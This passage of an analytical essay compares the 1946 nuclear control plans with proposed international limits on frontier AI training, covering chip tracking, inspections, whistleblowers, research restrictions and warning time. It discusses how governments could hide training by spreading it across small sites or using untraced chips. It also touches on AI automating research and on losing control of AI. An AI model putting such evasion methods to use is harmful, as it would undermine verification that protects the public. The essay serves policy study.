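These four limits cover the range of the proposed prohibitions. With a limit of 10^27, a site becomes a serious problem only when it is several times larger than the smallest site outsiders can usually find. A government that went to great lengths might still hide one with 40,000 chips. With a limit of 10^25, a site with about 400 chips is dangerous, and that is far too small to find with satellites or electricity records. With a limit of 10^24, 40 chips would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary server room.

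A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce against hidden sites, but it also permits more capable models. Each time more efficient training forces the limit down tenfold, inspectors have to search for sites a tenth the size.

### Training spread across many sites

So far the calculation assumes that the chips are in one place. In ordinary training they exchange updates after every step, which requires extremely fast connections and is a major reason developers build such large data centers. Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine the results. The copies diverge in the meantime, so some of the computation is wasted.

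Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between a single developer linking several data centers to train a model and a community of volunteers pooling their chips. Both make training harder to detect, but a government trying to evade an agreement would presumably link data centers.

Companies have a legitimate reason to link large sites, because one local power grid may not be able to supply a whole training run. In 2025 Sevilla and Troynikov concluded that it was technically feasible to link 23 large data centers, with a total power demand of 10 GW, using 4,800 km of optical fiber. Each of those sites would be easy to see. A network of small sites would be harder for inspectors to find, and the evidence about such networks is weaker.

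By mid-2025, startups had used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. The largest published run since then used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Covenant-72B, which has about 72 billion weights and matched the quality of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. Progress has been fast, but the run used about half the computation that the strictest proposal would allow, and roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

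Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modeled training at larger scales and found that training spread over sites too small to require registration could exceed the limits in every existing or proposed rule, though at a higher cost than in one data center. The model relies on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and extrapolates some results more than a hundredfold. It also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years. Rahman considers the overall finding robust but the numbers above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious and calls it unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier, but it warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

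If Rahman is right, the size of the largest hidden site matters less than the total number of hidden chips. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would all fall below the 10 MW level, but together they would have as many chips as a single site that is difficult to conceal. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Rahman agrees, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Spreading out a training run wastes computation, so it takes more chips in total, and a good chip register makes the extra chips harder to obtain.

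A register only helps with chips that someone has recorded. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips unaccounted for. If those chips were about as fast as an H100 and one government held them all, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month. To be sure that no one could perform that much computation in two years, governments would have to trace all but about 40,000 chips, or 99.8 percent of the total. Somewhat more could be missing if they were scattered and therefore less efficient. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow only a few hundred missing chips, and no inventory of 20 million is likely to be that accurate.

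## What a small expert community contributes

Even with a million untraced chips, a secret project to train a frontier model would need experts to design the training run, notice when it is going wrong and decide what to change. That gives inspectors another way to look for the project, because experts have employers and colleagues, and some of them talk. The 1946 planners also needed experts on their own side, to recognize a new route to the bomb. Later, governments sent scientists to work out with their rivals what inspectors could detect. All of this is easier in a small field, where people know one another.

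### How long skill delays a rival

The 1946 consultants didn't expect secrecy to protect the American monopoly for long. In the report the State Department published, they wrote that competent scientists throughout the world already knew most of the basic science. But they also counted among America's advantages "know-how obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". To explain the plan at the United Nations, the United States would have to disclose some secret theoretical knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five.

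Sociologists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, a skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else to ride. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends on such skill, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb, which is harder than copying it. The designers they interviewed at the two main American weapons laboratories insisted that computer simulations had not replaced human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

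MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from attempts to copy the first plutonium bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. British scientists, some of whom had worked at Los Alamos, also took longer than the Manhattan Project. However, the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so its designers might have had to wait for plutonium however skilled they were.

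In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Dennis attributes this partly to inexperience, though the designers were also trying new materials and techniques. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but according to Dennis this hardly sped up its program.

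The delay also shrinks as a technology matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it.

In AI, much of the skill is written into training code, which does the same thing for whoever copies it. Judgment about which ideas are worth trying at full scale is harder to copy. According to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people whose research matters to frontier AI. The number could be as low as a few thousand, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions, counting all software engineers. People who could lead a frontier training run are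 presumably much rarer, as master designers were at the weapons laboratories.

What these experts know spreads quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Scher expects a group relying on the open-source community's knowledge to be perhaps several months behind the frontier. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, even with Fuchs's help.

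But a secret project might take longer than three months to catch up. Raschka's figure comes from benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by training on a stronger model's answers without learning how that model was built. The developers that keep up also have plenty of chips and experienced staff, so their success doesn't show that fifty newcomers with smuggled chips could do the same. The need for skilled people may therefore delay a small group by a year or more, but it won't hold back the American or Chinese government, since both countries already have people who can train such models.

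A ban lasting decades might erode these skills, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to happen with bomb design. AI skills would probably erode more slowly, because the code and papers would survive and engineers could keep practicing on smaller models that the agreement allowed.

### Watching experts and hearing from them

The 1946 consultants thought that inspectors would have to check where scientists, many technicians and probably even students were working. Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot from what scientists stop doing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Inspectors could look for well-known AI researchers who leave their jobs and disappear from public view. They could do this for tens of thousands of people, but not for tens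 of millions. A halt in publication would also reveal less now, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

Governments can easily misuse this kind of monitoring. American officials investigated some of the scientists who most wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the FBI began investigating Albert Einstein in 1950 and eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on him. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting the physicist Leo Szilard after he published an open letter to Stalin that called for international control of atomic energy.

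Whistleblowers can tell inspectors about a project that nobody outside it suspects. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 staff has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent. The same chance for each of the 7,000 scientists in Iraq's secret nuclear program would have made a report almost certain within a year, yet the IAEA had only press rumors. The individual chance is much lower in a police state. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they don't when they all fear the same secret police. And many of those who work on a secret project may not know its purpose, as most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not.

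Baker and colleagues accept that whistleblower programs depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Governments could make reporting more likely by offering rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more than money where a government punishes relatives. An inspected state might see such offers as a way to recruit spies. Baker and colleagues would limit that risk by keeping reports confidential and narrow in scope.

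Inspectors can interview staff even if no one comes forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. AI inspectors could ask ten engineers separately what a cluster was doing in a particular week, then compare their answers with the power records. Ten people would find it hard to keep the details of a false story consistent.

Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher is unlikely to accuse a government that is listening. The UN Security Council tried to solve this problem in Iraq in 2002 by letting inspectors interview people without an Iraqi official present, and even take them and their families abroad. Many of the scientists still insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. Lie detectors would not solve the problem, because studies have not established that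 they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation, although a false one could ruin an innocent person's career.

Whistleblower programs and interviews work best in countries where people can safely criticize the government. China could probably learn more from American researchers than the United States could from Chinese ones, so American negotiators would have reason to want other evidence too.

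### Staffing the inspectorate

The estimate of 300 inspectors for one enrichment plant also raised the question of who would take the job. The consultants expected the work to be mostly auditing and looking for bad faith, and thought its appeal "pathetically inadequate". They compared the likely recruits with the men who had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Airlines, by contrast, had attracted able young people because air transport was new and growing.

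The consultants proposed that the Atomic Development Authority do research and build reactors as well as inspect. They thought research would keep its staff as inventive as the people trying to evade them, and doubted that police work alone could do so.

The IAEA's record suggests that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was too pessimistic about recruitment. The agency covers the whole world with a few hundred inspectors, and it doesn't lead in reactor or weapons research. But the report's concern about expertise was justified in Iraq, where inspectors needed Manhattan Project veterans to recognize the calutron magnets in photographs. An agency can borrow such people from governments, but an inspected state may then suspect them of spying, as Iraq did with some reason.

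An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than any international agency. Copying the 1946 solution would also be risky, because an agency that trained frontier models to stay ahead of everyone else would be creating the systems that the agreement was meant to prevent. The consultants accepted a similar risk with research on atomic explosives, but anyone who stole the Authority's bomb designs would still have needed fissile material.

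The agency could do research on verification instead. Its staff could try to hide training from their own monitors, for example, or study how far developers can spread a training run across small sites. This would give good researchers interesting problems without advancing frontier AI. A ban on frontier training would also make hiring easier, because many experts would need new jobs and inspectors would have fewer new methods to learn.

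Some of the staff could work full time inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at organizations likely to break research rules. A resident inspector would get to know a company much better than a visiting one could. But the nuclear inspectors are Americans at American plants, while a foreign inspector who spent every day at OpenAI or DeepSeek would learn a great deal that those companies want to keep from their rivals.

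### A channel between rivals

Scientists began arguing for international control of atomic energy before the first bomb was ready. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the idea to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

American scientists had more success in drafting the plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Oppenheimer taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and wrote much of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Scientists also predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb more accurately than Groves did. But they were unprepared when Truman appointed Baruch to present the plan and let him change it. Truman thought Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". George Kennan of the State Department described other scientists as politically "as innocent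 as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the scientists' ineffective response to their distance from decision-makers, and advise experts to find political allies.

During the Cold War, scientists from East and West found other ways to talk. In July 1957, twenty-two of them met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, for the first of the Pugwash Conferences. Participants at these conferences spoke for themselves and could try out ideas without committing their governments.

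A year later governments sent their own experts to Geneva to work out whether violations of a nuclear test ban could be detected. After seven weeks the Western and Soviet-bloc experts agreed that a network of about 180 control posts, with some on-site inspections, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. The agreement didn't last. New data from American underground tests showed that small explosions would be harder than expected to distinguish from earthquakes, and American scientists calculated that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Soviet officials resisted reopening the Geneva findings.

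The experts couldn't decide how much risk of cheating was acceptable. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

From 1976, seismologists in an international Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data, which they then tested in large trials. They couldn't make governments want a ban on all nuclear tests, but their work gave negotiators much of the monitoring system they needed when they drafted one in the 1990s. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its stations detected all six of North Korea's tests.

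In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that a group of American scientists and strategists developed the modern idea of arms control, won over their own government and helped spread the idea to the Soviet Union. In his account, this led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Adler called such a group an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share knowledge, standards of evidence and goals. His argument is plausible but hard to prove, because both governments had their own reasons to avoid an expensive arms race.

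Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to take on a similar role, and cite Pugwash as a model. They also describe how experts helped verify a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Inspectors could then check compliance while learning little else about the missiles, which made the trade-off between access and secrecy much less severe.

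American and Chinese engineers could do the same for AI by jointly testing power sensors or network gateways, even before their governments agree on any limits. They already read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Seismologists on both sides could share earthquake data without giving away a product, but many of the best AI researchers work for competing companies, and even discussing how to detect a training run could reveal how their employers train models.

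### Which research limits can inspectors check?

A limit on chips weakens as researchers find ways to train models with fewer of them, so some proposals would restrict that research too. Scher describes 28 ways to verify such restrictions. He leaves open what research to prohibit, but his analysis suggests that some kinds would be much easier to monitor than others.

The most important factor is the size of the experiments. In an earlier study, Barnett looked at the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. However, researchers often need larger experiments to learn which methods still work at scale, and those experiments are easier to detect.

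Scher would have inspectors check the training code run on monitored clusters for new methods. A secret laboratory might discover something useful on a few chips, but it couldn't use the discovery in a large declared data center without revealing it to the inspectors. This check fails if the laboratory also has a large secret data center.

| Research limit | Possible check | What could escape | Cost to researchers |
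|---|---|---|---|
| No new training methods on declared clusters | Automated review of training code | Methods used only at secret sites | Companies must expose code to the review software |
| No better AI chips | Monitoring of design software and chip factories | Designs made with a state's own tools | Chip designers lose some secrecy |
| No improvements in training data | Records of the data, with tests for prohibited kinds | Improvements that are hard to define | Inspectors need access to valuable data |
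| No small experiments on new methods | Whistleblowers, intelligence and monitoring of work computers | Work on a few private chips | Close surveillance of individuals |

The first two limits look the most practical, since inspectors would deal only with large clusters and a handful of chip companies. A ban on small experiments would require the most surveillance and still miss many of them. Rules on data are difficult because better data may simply come from careful editing.

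Scher also lists measures that would change how researchers work. They might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, and work in secure rooms without their phones. Monitoring software could record what they did on their computers. American law has some precedents. Ethics boards approve medical studies before they start, and information about nuclear weapons design is secret by default.

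Nuclear weapons design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while a more efficient training method could help a hospital as much as a company building a frontier model. Scher acknowledges that nobody can easily predict where research will lead. If they could go to prison for guessing wrong, many researchers would avoid legal work that resembled banned work. Scher expects criminal penalties to reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, although he calls the figure speculative.

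He also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Measures such as whistleblower channels carry little of this risk. Automated review can be less intrusive than human inspection if the software reports only suspected violations, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody could fool or bypass it.

The 1946 consultants thought it hopeless to police scientific curiosity, and warned that such attempts had led to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars". They could leave most atomic research free because no discovery they foresaw would remove the need for uranium. An AI agreement that left most research free would gradually become less able to control training.

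Restrictions on publication would also make it harder for experts from rival countries to talk. If researchers needed permission to share their work, conferences would be less useful for building trust. An agreement could reduce the damage by exempting research on verification, and perhaps on safety, though some of that research also helps people build more capable models.

### When AI agents do the research

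The argument so far has assumed that people do the research. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents inside the company completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

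People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with an agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights. Another member of the research staff had no confidence that people would long keep their advantage in generating ideas.

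Agents have also done badly when left to choose their own direction. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed promising ideas but dropped them after weak tests, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. They lacked judgment, which is the part of research that is hardest to write down. The experiment covered only two papers and predates the GPT-6 models.

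If agents acquire that judgment, skill will no longer be much of a barrier. The Soviet Union couldn't copy an American designer's experience along with the blueprints, but a government that stole a model's weights could run thousands of copies of an expert. It might not have to steal them. If the three-month gap Raschka found also applies to research ability, agents as good as the best public ones will soon be available to download. Scher points out that secret research now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI can do the experts' work.

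Whistleblowing would also become less likely. If 50 people using AI agents could do the work of 1,000, and each still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report would fall from 63 to 5 percent. A government could also choose the 50 most loyal people. Interviewers would have fewer people to question and fewer accounts to compare.

Agents would also make inspection easier. They can read far more code than a human team, so the inspectorate could be smaller. Monitoring an agent also raises fewer objections than monitoring a person, and every request to an agent in a declared data center could pass through software that screens for prohibited research. But inspectors would need to know that the software worked as claimed and that nobody was disguising the requests. The software would not cover agents running on undeclared chips.

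Human experts would still be useful as a channel between rival governments, because each needs people it trusts to explain what a monitoring system can detect. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that AI systems could eventually join these discussions. But a government would probably be reluctant to take technical advice from a model its rival had trained.

Scher would try to slow the change by limiting models' ability to do AI research, for instance by capping code at 5 percent of a model's training data. Inspectors could then test what the model can do, but no test can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. Such a rule would also come too late for models that companies have already trained.

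How much an agreement can rely on people therefore depends on when it starts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI still rarely do high-level planning, but the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whistleblowers and interviews are among the few methods governments could use immediately, but if OpenAI succeeds, they may lose much of their value before the monitoring hardware is ready to replace them.

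## Warning time, enforcement and agreement between rivals

Whistleblowers, sensors and inspectors can reveal a violation, but they can't stop it. Other countries need enough time to respond and the willingness to do so. Warning time is the time between the detection of a violation and the moment the violator gains what the agreement prohibited.

Suppose a violator needs time T to get from its first prohibited step to the result it wants. If other countries take time D to detect the violation and time R to respond, they can stop it only if

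T − D ≥ R

The left side is the warning time. Better inspection reduces D, but the 1946 planners also tried to increase T, so that even an open violation would take a long time to benefit the violator.

### What the planners expected after a seizure

A government could have sent its army to seize the Atomic Development Authority's plants on its territory, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the plants would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

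Baruch was less reassuring, telling the UN commission in *The Baruch Plan* that a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. A country starting from nothing might need several years. His estimates are compatible with the consultants' because his were for the time to a single bomb and theirs for the time to an arsenal. He added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb.

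The consultants wanted the Authority to lengthen this period by keeping its stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, too dilute for weapons. This mattered because a well-prepared state can turn plutonium metal into weapon parts within days. A country that seized a large stock of it would have needed far less than a year to make weapons.

If a country seized some of the Authority's plants, which would be spread around the world, its rivals could start making bombs in the plants on their own soil. A seizure would be obvious to everyone, including voters, whose support a government might need before it could act. The plan could not prevent a great power from arming, but it would give that country's rivals early warning and a fairly equal position from which to start arming themselves.

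### Who gives up what first

In 1946 only the United States had bombs and the plants to make them, so an even start was still some years away. The consultants had not intended to say much about how to reach it, and their first draft specified little more than a survey of raw materials as the first step.

Acheson's committee insisted on a timetable for giving up the American bomb in stages. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb all at once, he argued, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. The consultants worried that a timetable would look like an accusation of bad faith, but they decided that somebody else would write one if they refused.

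The final text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixes only the first step, which was for the Authority to get control of raw materials before it did anything else important. Governments would negotiate the schedule on which the United States handed over Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos, its fissile material and its bombs. The consultants thought the order of these transfers might decide whether nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once accepted.

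The United States would also release its secrets in stages. In December 1945 seven Manhattan Project scientists had sorted them into those the government should publish at once, those it should publish eventually, and those it should keep secret until international control was effective. The consultants thought UN negotiators needed facts from the first group and about a third of the second. The Authority would get practical knowledge of each activity when it was ready to take over that activity, and information on bomb design could be withheld until late in the process.

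Throughout the transition, the United States would have plants on its own soil, so it would be ahead if the plan collapsed. That gave the Soviet Union good reason to object. Zaidi and Dafoe note that *Pravda*, in its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of them.

### Baruch's punishments and the Soviet ban

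Baruch's main addition was punishment. Nations would fix penalties in advance for possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing a plant, obstructing the Authority, or running a dangerous project without a license. Most of these offenses would occur before a bomb was finished, so punishment could start early. But under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic cases because the time between a violation and a bomb would be too short for a long debate.

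The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international agency would in reality be "probably… American".

Acheson, Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause banning vetoes was pointless as well as provocative. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by war, without the Council's permission. Their argument is convincing for a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States, but the ban could matter more when the violator is a small country with a protector on the Council. Baruch had told the public that punishment was the central issue, which made it hard for him to compromise.

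Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied to Baruch five days later. He proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Each country would then have six months to pass laws against violations, and would police itself. The Department of Energy notes that he put off measures to ensure compliance until after the ban was in force.

The Soviet government wanted the bombs eliminated before it admitted inspectors, because secrecy about the location of its factories was a large part of its defense against an atomic attack. The American government would not accept this because it relied on the bomb to counter the Soviet armies in Europe, and it wanted to inspect the Soviet Union before giving the bomb up.

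That fear was reasonable. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about where Soviet atomic plants were. A survey of Soviet uranium mines and plants would have given them much of the target list they lacked. Several American generals favored a preventive war, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening one. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and the demand that one side reveal itself first made it worse.

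Disarmament would have been easier to check in the late 1940s than at any time since. In *A forerunner of the NPT*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was the French delegation's scientific adviser, puts the American stock at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948. He argues that the United States could not have hidden a significant number when it had so few, whereas a country with thousands easily could.

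### The Soviet proposal of 1947

The Soviet position on inspection changed. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the delegation's "passive defense" made the country look opposed to any control. The following month Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals. Stalin approved the addition in two days, according to cables published by the Wilson Center.

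On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a detailed version. Countries would keep their own mines and plants, and an International Control Commission would inspect them periodically. Its inspectors could weigh and analyse material, check the accounts and ask governments for explanations. They could carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. If they found one, they would recommend a response to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

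| Question | American plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | An international agency | National governments |
| What happens first? | A survey and control of raw materials | A ban on bombs and their destruction |
| How do inspectors work? | Free access, often while running the plants | Periodic visits from 1947, with special investigations |
| Who can block punishment? | No single country | Any permanent member of the Security Council |

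Most of the Soviet proposal is close to what the IAEA does today, though its inspectors would also have visited uranium mines, which present safeguards exempt. But Gromyko refused continuous inspection, which he said would amount to management, and still insisted that the ban take effect before the inspection treaty was concluded.

The day after the speech, Goldschmidt wrote home that the chance of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Western majority never treated the Soviet proposal as a basis for negotiation and rejected it in April 1948 by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt helped write the reasons for the rejection. He and three colleagues objected that the proposal could not prevent the diversion of material, had no effective way to find secret plants, and provided no prompt enforcement. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a country to renounce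 the bomb without assurance that all others would be prevented from making it.

Their first two criticisms describe real weaknesses in the safeguards that followed, as Iraq later showed. But Goldschmidt pointed out in 1986 that 127 countries had since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and done what he and his colleagues had called unrealistic.

### Could the two sides have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. Stalin had started a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, opposed foreign inspectors and expected to catch up. Many American officials thought their nuclear monopoly would last for years and give them influence over the Soviet Union, so they saw little need for concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine an agreement only in very different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating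 successor.

Goldschmidt wondered whether he had helped to destroy a unique chance. He suggested that if negotiations on inspection had been well advanced when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, it and the United States might have settled for small arsenals and kept other countries from acquiring any, before the hydrogen bomb was developed. He didn't believe that either country would have given up the bomb in 1948.

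The Soviet cables support the pessimists somewhat more than they support Goldschmidt. Stalin risked nothing by approving inspections if he expected the West to reject them, and according to the Wilson Center's account, his close attention to the talks doesn't mean he wanted them to succeed. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is good evidence that Stalin would not have accepted complete disarmament, but much weaker evidence that he would have rejected a treaty that left both countries with a few bombs. Nobody tested the Soviet offer by accepting its inspections and negotiating over when the American bombs would be eliminated.

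### North Korea had years of warning against it

The argument over punishment was hypothetical in 1946. North Korea made it a practical one.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material. The IAEA told the Security Council in 1993 that the declaration included a nearly finished plant for extracting plutonium, which North Korea called a Radiochemical Laboratory, and a small quantity of plutonium that it said it had separated in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and the results did not match the declaration, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

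American intelligence had found two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste and that North Korea had tried to camouflage. Waste can show how much plutonium an operator has extracted, so inspectors asked to see the sites, but North Korea refused. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency invoked its right to a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea refused again. On 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May, 40 days later, the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

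By then North Korea had announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. The United States considered bombing the plutonium plants in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The United States instead negotiated a freeze in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

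The freeze was useful because inspectors stayed at the plants continuously and could see that they were shut. But almost a decade later the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration, so the question that had started the crisis remained open. In late 2002, after the United States accused it of running a separate, secret enrichment program, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that its earlier notice of withdrawal had only one day left, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

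More than thirteen years passed between the referral and the test. The 1946 consultants would have welcomed that much warning. The inspectors did their work with a few samples and within about a year of gaining access, so the failure was in the response.

A Security Council without a veto might have imposed sanctions earlier, but they would have had little effect without the cooperation of China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel. The disagreement behind the veto therefore mattered more than the veto itself. After the test, the Council imposed sanctions with China's support, but North Korea kept its bombs.

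North Korea was also poor and isolated. If the violator were the United States or China, other countries could do less to punish it, and their most credible response would be to stop complying too.

### How much warning would an AI agreement give?

A country that openly broke an AI agreement could expel the inspectors, cut their seals and start training on chips it already had. Other countries would know at once, as they would have known if a country had seized an atomic plant. But the violator would not need to build anything, and it could have its code and data ready.

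The table shows how long the training would take if each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the same assumption used for hidden sites.

| H100-equivalents used | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 700,000 | 41 days | 14 months | 11 years |
| 5 million | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |

The middle row represents a cluster about the size of Amazon and Anthropic's site in Indiana. It could pass 10^27 FLOP, the higher of the proposed limits, in about the time the Security Council took to call on North Korea to comply. The bottom row represents up to a third of the world's AI computing capacity. No developer could easily coordinate so many chips in one run, so the training times in that row are lower bounds. After the main run, the country would still need weeks or months to post-train the model and put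 it to use.

Nobody knows how much compute a violator would need to gain an advantage, so nobody knows which column matters. Crossing a legal limit gains a violator little unless the resulting model is much more capable than those everyone already has. If training such a model takes 10^28 FLOP, a site like the one in Indiana would give other countries more than a year of warning, about as much as the consultants expected from a seizure. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, the warning shrinks to six weeks. A violator that improved an existing model instead of starting from scratch might need even less compute.

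A secret project has fewer chips and so takes longer. If it needed two years and inspectors found it halfway through, other countries would have a year to respond. The most dangerous violator may be a country that accumulates many legal chips while obeying the rules and then breaks them, because it could finish sooner and leave others less time to respond.

Copying a model's weights can reduce the warning time to nothing. If an agreement forbids a country to have a dangerous model that already exists, the violation is complete when the country finishes copying the weights, and detecting the theft a week later doesn't undo it. Other countries could still try to cut off its supply of chips, which would limit how many copies of the model it could run.

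Scher and colleagues expect that AI able to automate AI research might produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. A violator with a small lead could then extend it while other governments were still arguing about whether the evidence was good enough. Nobody has seen such a feedback loop run to that point, and a shortage of chips might slow it. But if the forecast is right, a response that required proof of a large lead would come too late.

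Governments could copy the 1946 remedy by keeping large data centers in several countries, so that a violator's rivals could resume training immediately. This would help restore the balance if governments fear a rival's military advantage, but if they fear that people will lose control of the AI itself, a second rushed project would add to the danger. The consultants did not face this difficulty because a bomb could not act on its own.

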